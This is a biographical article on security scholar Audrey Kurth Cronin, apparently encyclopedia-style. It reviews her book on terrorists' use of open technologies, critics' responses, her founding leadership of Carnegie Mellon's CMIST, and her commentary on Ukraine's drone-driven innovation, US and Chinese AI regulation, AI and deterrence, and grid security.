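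Cronin places weapons on a scale of autonomy, as described in *SWJ Book Review − Power to the People* (Stiles, 2023). An automatic weapon reacts to a signal from its surroundings. A semi-autonomous one can propose an action but needs human approval, and a supervised one acts by itself unless a person intervenes. Fully autonomous systems are at the far end of the scale, and she equated these with AI and said they did not yet exist. She expected nonstate groups to use the lower levels but thought they were unlikely to obtain full AI. That part of the book has dated fastest, because companies have since given ordinary users access to AI far more capable than anything available in 2019.

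### What she wants governments to do

In her proposals for democracies, Cronin first wants inventors and manufacturers to learn how people might misuse their products and to warn the public and lawmakers. Profit drives these technologies to spread, Hammes explains, so governments should threaten the profits of companies that hide the risks. Cronin also wants regulation, including security standards for internet-connected devices and legal rights over personal data, and she wants schools and governments to teach people to recognize manipulation online.

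Cronin's historical argument for regulation is that European countries controlled dynamite and had fewer bombings, while the United States did not control it and the bombings continued. Anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934. But European police forces also began to cooperate across borders, which Cronin calls essential, so regulation does not fully explain the difference. Hammes adds that the American bombings stopped only when the country dealt with the social grievances behind them.

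Cronin thinks it is too late for the US armed forces to take back the lead in digital technology, and she opposes copying Russia and China by forcing companies to serve military aims. She would rather let people move in and out of military service without harming their careers, and make government contracts less burdensome for small firms. Otherwise, she argues, the officers responsible for new technology will never have worked at a start-up or learned to deal with one.

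### What the reviewers doubted

Randall Law, a historian of terrorism who introduced the H-Diplo roundtable, called the book the best widely available work on terrorism and technology. He praised her for publishing her data but regretted that she relied on David Rapoport's division of modern terrorism into four waves, which leaves out the Ku Klux Klan.

Deborah Avant, a political scientist, asked why Cronin had chosen dynamite and the Kalashnikov over other weapons, such as other small arms. Cronin replied that she wanted to know why these two had so much more influence than the rest, not to sample all lethal technologies. She said she had also examined rival firearms and explosives that failed to catch on. This is a good answer, since a theory of why weapons spread has to explain why some did not. But with about a dozen traits and two main successes, nobody can tell which traits are necessary.

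The second case, the Kalashnikov, presents a bigger difficulty. By Cronin's own account it was a closed innovation, and it spread because the Soviet government decided to export it and license its production. Law nevertheless listed it among the products of open revolutions. The rifle supports Cronin's list of traits and shows what can happen after a government allows a weapon to spread, but only dynamite is an example of a civilian invention becoming a terrorist weapon.

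Matthew Ormsbee, an Air Force captain, made a related objection when he reviewed *Power to the People* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. He thought it "a significant leap" from an explosive and an assault rifle, both lethal by design, to social media and 3-D printers. The objection is fair for social media but weaker for drones, which armed groups had already turned into weapons before the book came out.

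Avant also pointed out that almost everything on Cronin's list describes a useful consumer product. A cheap, easy-to-use product helps a climate activist as much as a bomber, so a regulator who acted on the list alone would restrict many harmless products. Cronin agrees that most of these technologies do more good than harm, and she calls for a "middle way" between repression and neglect. But she does not explain in her reply how to tell the dangerous products from the rest.

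The two also disagreed about governments. Avant thought Cronin assumed that states keep order, and so neglected how states themselves use technology. Cronin answered that her question was how nonstate actors innovate, and that the book describes many abuses by states, from the National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against American strikers in 1892 to the Soviet suppression of Hungary. Cronin (2020) had also criticized her own government in *The Age of Open Assassination*, calling American killings of terrorists and other enemies a strategic mistake, because the ban on assassination protects powerful countries. She still relies mainly on states to regulate, however.

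Spindel pointed out that Nobel had no idea who was using his dynamite, whereas drones made by the Chinese company DJI sent their location back to the manufacturer. A company that can track its products after selling them may be able to stop some attacks, which weakens Cronin's comparison of digital weapons to dynamite but strengthens her case for holding companies responsible. Spindel also thought the focus on jihadists distracted from the broader argument. Cronin accepted this and explained that ISIS had been the most innovative terrorist group while she was writing.

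The physicist Ruth Howes, who reviewed the book for the American Physical Society, thought the conclusion was its weakest part. In her view, Cronin had not made a strong case that terrorists could carry out the attacks she feared.

### Since 2020

Armed groups have since used cheap drones much as Cronin expected. Hamas used them against Israeli observation posts on October 7, 2023. Rebels in Myanmar, many of whom took up arms after the 2021 coup, have used commercial drones and 3-D-printed firearms. Drug cartels in Mexico, guerrillas in Colombia and jihadists in the Sahel have also attacked with drones.

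Most of these attacks took place in wars or in territory that armed groups already contested. Elsewhere, terrorists have mostly kept to older methods. The gunmen who killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 used assault rifles and fire, and the man who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 drove a truck into a crowd. Cronin predicted that terrorists would add to their methods, not that they would give up guns and bombs, so this pattern does not refute her, but it does suggest that the experts who called terrorists conservative were largely right about attacks outside war zones.

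Governments have learned to use the same technology. The rebels' drones surprised Myanmar's army, but it then acquired large numbers of its own and retook some of the territory it had lost. Cronin's list helps predict which technologies armed groups will adopt, but not whether they will keep the advantage.

Some of her examples since the book are weaker. She told the roundtable that the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, illustrated the risks she had described. The rioters did not rely on new weapons, though the attack may show how people mobilize online. After a man blew up his vehicle in Nashville on Christmas Day 2020, she wrote in an article subtitled "We Saw this Coming" that nobody should be surprised if the motive proved to be fear of 5G phone networks. In March 2021, the FBI concluded that he had meant to kill himself and found no broader ideological motive.

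### Honors

*Power to the People* won the Neave Book Prize in November 2020. The Airey Neave Trust gives the prize for the most significant, original and practically valuable contribution to the understanding of terrorism. According to Professional Security (2024), it was the third such prize, covered books from 2018 to 2020 and came with £5,000 from the terrorism reinsurer Pool Re.

The book was also shortlisted for the 2020 Lionel Gelber Prize, a Canadian award for books on international affairs. The citation, in the Munk School's *Power to the People*, praises its "calm voice." Howes had been tempted to dismiss the book as alarmist until she saw how much data Cronin had collected. *Foreign Affairs* named it one of the best books of 2019. In 2020 American University's School of International Service gave Cronin its award for outstanding scholarship and research.

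Cronin is also a life member of the Council on Foreign Relations and has chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Agenda Council on Terrorism. bepress' *About Audrey Cronin* lists both roles without dates.

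## What has she done at Carnegie Mellon?

Cronin joined Carnegie Mellon University on January 1, 2023, and began turning its political science unit into the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Security and Technology. She became Trustees Professor of Security and Technology and the institute's founding director. The provost, James Garrett, announced her appointment on August 15 after a worldwide search, during which Mark Kamlet, an economist and former provost, ran the unit as interim director.

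Carnegie Mellon had replaced "Security" with "Strategy" in the institute's name by December 6, 2023, according to an editor's note in its *Audrey Kurth Cronin To Lead Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology*. The initials, CMIST, stayed the same. The note gives no reason for the change, but a think tank in California was already using the name Institute for Security and Technology.

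Cronin is still the director. Regan's June article for the institute, *Critical Crossroads* (2026), calls her that, and CMIST's *News Archive* (2026) records no change through the end of October.

### What she inherited

Cronin is the founding director of CMIST, but much of the organization already existed. It had been the Institute for Politics and Strategy, part of the Dietrich College of Humanities and Social Sciences, and already had political scientists, students and degree programs. The Friedman Fellowships, which connect students with work in Washington, are 25 years old. The Master of Information Technology Strategy already had alumni when CMIST held a roundtable for them in August 2023.

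The institute had a new subject. Garrett wanted CMIST to connect the university's technical research on security with the study of its ethical, social, political and economic effects. Richard Scheines, the dean of Dietrich College, said his college would administer the institute but that the institute would work across the whole university.

### How the institute works

Carnegie Mellon students still study political science and international relations at CMIST. Students in the information technology master's program finish with a project for a company, nonprofit or educational organization. The institute's Washington center runs a semester program that combines courses with internships in congressional offices, government agencies and think tanks. It also plans to take undergraduates from any major to Washington for five days during spring break in 2027.

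An undated CMIST staff page lists 13 core faculty besides Cronin, 15 staff and 9 affiliated professors. Most of the affiliates are computer scientists or engineers. One affiliate, Lorrie Cranor, directs CyLab, the university's security and privacy institute. Cronin calls CMIST a "Team of Teams" in her director's welcome. Its partners include the School of Computer Science, the Software Engineering Institute and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center.

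The armed forces also send officers to CMIST for an academic year of research. The staff page lists four, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Coast Guard. Lieutenant Colonel Glen Nettrour, the Army War College's fellow in 2025–26, worked on strategy for autonomous drones. Major Gabrielle Nesburg used her fellowship to build a prototype AI system for cybersecurity analysts, who have to turn intelligence into plans quickly enough to keep up with automated attackers.

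*New Faculty and Fellows Expand CMIST Offerings* (Marcellus, 2026) reported that four people joined CMIST in January 2026. Mieke Eoyang, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, became a visiting professor and began teaching courses on Congress, US-China stability and the law of offensive cyber operations. Phoebe Benich and John Costello, who had both worked in the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, became nonresident fellows. The fourth, law professor Ashley London, teaches a course on the legal profession.

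### What its people have produced

Cronin moderated most of the institute's public events on AI in 2025–26. Among the speakers, Eoyang and Greg Touhill, a retired brigadier general, said that nuclear weapons and cyberattacks had some built-in limits, while AI tests how fast the military can adapt. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, warned of a "double black box": the executive branch keeps its operations secret, and machine-learning systems are hard to understand even from the inside, so it is very difficult to judge whether an automated cyber operation is legal. Jon Alterman, who had introduced the roundtable on *How Terrorism Ends*, spoke about the war with Iran and observed that countries can now destroy things faster than they can build them, and far faster than they can change how institutions behave.

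In the past two years, Cronin's colleagues have written much more about technology than she has. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz wrote about how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Schwartz, John Chin and Haleigh Bartos wrote about how drones make civil wars worse, a subject close to that of *Power to the People*. Eoyang argued in September 2025 that military AI needs guardrails to remain useful. Harry Krejsa, who directs studies at the Washington office, writes about energy and cybersecurity.

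Much of the other commentary that CMIST lists is ordinary political science, on coups, redistricting or North Korea. Computer scientists are rarely among the authors. The list leaves out most academic research, but it suggests that the institute has been better at bringing disciplines together for events than for joint writing.

The institute's web pages list nine articles Cronin has published since July 2023, one with a coauthor. Six are about terrorism, including four on Hamas. The other three are about technology, the most recent from January 2024.

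### Ukraine

Cronin began commenting on the war in Ukraine in 2022, while she was still at American University. According to her Carnegie Mellon profile, she discussed the war's technology on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast. She also wrote in *The Washington Post* about whether Ukraine could become neutral as Austria did, a case she covered in her first book.

During Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, Cronin (2023) made her main argument in *Open Source Technology and Public-Private Innovation Are the Key to Ukraine's Strategic Resilience*. She wrote that Ukraine had survived largely because its citizens, companies and soldiers combined cheap, widely available technologies faster than Russia could. She thought analysts paid too much attention to single weapons and too little to how the technologies worked together.

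She described the system in four steps. First, Ukrainians collected information from commercial satellites, hobby drones and ordinary phones. In the first month of the invasion, 260,000 people reported Russian activity through Diia, a government app. Second, Starlink satellite terminals and hundreds of local internet and mobile providers carried the data. Third, software sorted the reports, recognized faces and probably transcribed Russian radio traffic. Fourth, soldiers used the results to choose what to attack. By November 2022, officials credited Delta, a digital map system, with helping to destroy at least 1,500 targets.

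Cronin argued that the counteroffensive gave up these advantages to fight the kind of war that suited Russia, which had more soldiers, more firepower and three times Ukraine's population. She wanted the West to put more resources into Brave1, the portal Ukraine had launched that April to connect companies with the military, instead of expecting conscripts to master Western combined-arms tactics quickly. She also wanted democracies to teach their citizens digital skills, and how to resist psychological manipulation, long before a war.

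The counteroffensive failed to break through the Russian defenses, as she had feared. That does not show that her alternative would have worked better, because she did not explain how faster innovation would retake occupied land. Her praise of Brave1 has held up well. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute, presents Brave1 as part of a model of continuous, decentralized innovation that Europe should learn from.

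She was too optimistic about how long Ukraine's lead would last. She acknowledged that Russian soldiers were buying drones and copying Ukrainian tactics, but she thought their superiors sometimes stifled them. Russia later mass-produced attack drones and widely used drones guided by fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot stop.

### The power of technology companies

Much of the technology in Cronin's article on Ukraine is not "open" in the sense she uses in *Power to the People*. Anyone can buy a hobby drone, but Palantir, which supplied software for analyzing satellite images, chooses its customers, and SpaceX can restrict Starlink after selling it. Cronin wrote that SpaceX had tried to stop Ukraine from using Starlink for offensive operations, but that Ukrainian forces reported only minor disruptions. Two weeks later, the public learned that Elon Musk had refused to activate Starlink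 near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet.

Cronin's main point about decentralization was that a network with many suppliers can survive the loss of one. Having many suppliers offers less protection when one company provides something no other can. According to Carnegie Endowment research (2025), private firms increasingly manage, and sometimes dominate, the digital infrastructure that armed forces need, and governments are partly responsible because they deregulated and outsourced the development of technology. Cronin says something similar about the American decision in 1993 to turn information technology over to commerce.

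She has also written a paper for the Kissinger Center titled "How Private Tech Companies Are Reshaping Great Power Competition." In her newspaper commentary, she has been much more critical of AI companies than of those that helped Ukraine.

### American and Chinese rules for AI

In an opinion article that Fox News published on July 18, 2023, Cronin argued that China and the United States were regulating AI in opposite ways. She wrote that China had strict rules for companies but no visible rules for its military, while the United States had careful rules for its military but had done nothing to regulate the release of chatbots to the public.

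As evidence on China, she cited draft rules from April 2023 that banned discrimination by AI systems, made companies liable for harm and required a security assessment before release. Cronin thought such measures would benefit people in democracies too. But the rules also required AI products to follow "socialist core values," and she thought the government's first priority was political control.

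On the American side, she cited the military's ethical principles for AI and a January 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. She said the companies, by contrast, were competing for market share "heedless of the dangers to the public." She listed disinformation, malicious code, new biological toxins, sudden job losses and damage to democracy among the dangers. She rejected the common objection that regulation at home would let China win, arguing that China's own rules were strict and that Baidu's chatbot was years behind ChatGPT. She also thought that bureaucracy and culture, not regulation, were slowing the American military's use of AI.

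Two details in Cronin's article need correcting. She wrote that the Pentagon directive puts autonomous weapons under human control, but the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and allows some fully autonomous weapons after senior officials review them. China had also published its final rules five days before the article appeared, and they were milder than the draft.

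American policy has changed twice since then. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Lawfare, he did so largely because of the argument Cronin had rejected, that regulation would hold American companies back in a race with China.

By 2026, the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, so Cronin had overestimated how much regulation was holding Chinese companies back. But their progress supports her larger point that a country can regulate public AI and remain competitive.

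Her contrast between a careful Pentagon and careless companies has also become dated. In 2026, the Defense Department was in an escalating dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted tighter limits on military uses of AI than the Pentagon did. CSET's *'Designed to Wreak Havoc'* (2026) notes the dispute.

### Could AI lead to war?

*The National Interest* published *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?* on January 30, 2024. CMIST credits the article to Patrick M. Cronin and Audrey Kurth Cronin, but the Hudson Institute, where he holds the chair in Asia-Pacific security, credits only him. The article focuses on China and North Korea, which is closer to his usual work than to hers, so it is weaker evidence of her views than the articles she wrote alone.

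The article is about deterrence, which works only if an adversary believes a threat. Chinese or North Korean planners might think that an AI model could predict what the United States would do. They might then dismiss American warnings, or conclude that they had found a safe way to seize control of Taiwan. A model could also give them an accurate picture of the danger and make war less likely. The Cronins wrote that nobody knew which outcome was more likely, and that this uncertainty was destabilizing.

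The Cronins' evidence was thin. A Chinese military research paper described experiments that used commercial chatbots to predict how opposing forces would behave, and an American researcher had found that North Korea was using machine learning in war games about artillery. Neither case involved a government using AI to decide whether to start a war, but the Cronins treated the move from battlefield tactics to national strategy as a likely next step.

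The Cronins recommended military talks with China and other adversaries, war games that test AI in strategic planning, and better training for officials. They also wanted to renew some version of the US-China agreement on scientific cooperation. The two governments held talks on AI in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In December the governments renewed the science agreement in a narrower form. China split up the force behind the chatbot experiments in April 2024. None of these steps deals directly with the Cronins' main worry, that leaders may trust a model's prediction too much.

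### Electricity for AI, and newer comments

In July 2025, Cronin commented briefly on AI in *Power Shift*, a Carnegie Mellon University article about AI's growing demand for electricity. She called the expansion "a prime opportunity to harden our infrastructure against cyber threats," because utilities could replace vulnerable old equipment with technology that is easier to defend.

This is plausible, but new equipment can also create weaknesses. *Power Shift* itself warns that security gaps widen as the grid becomes more digital. It also describes Carnegie Mellon researchers' interviews with 18 grid security specialists, who disagreed widely about how likely or dangerous the main threats were. That April, Krejsa and Mark Montgomery had written that AI's demand for power was "painting a target" on the energy system.

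The federal government has since issued Executive Order 14421, which directs agencies to protect the expanding grid. CMIST supports the aim but warns against banning whole categories of equipment. It argues in a report that the cyber risk comes from software, firmware and remote access, and that parts without any of these pose no cyber risk of their own. This adds to Cronin's brief comment by identifying which parts of a new grid have to be secure.

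In 2026 Cronin has appeared in the press mostly in connection with war and terrorism. CMIST lists her among the experts in "Iran Is Teaching Us Something About the American War Machine," David Wallace-Wells's April 15 article in *The New York Times*. She also published an article on David Rapoport and his theory of the four waves of terrorism, and another in *Foreign Affairs* called "How al-Qaeda Ended." Its title is a past-tense version of that of her 2006 article, "How al-Qaida Ends."
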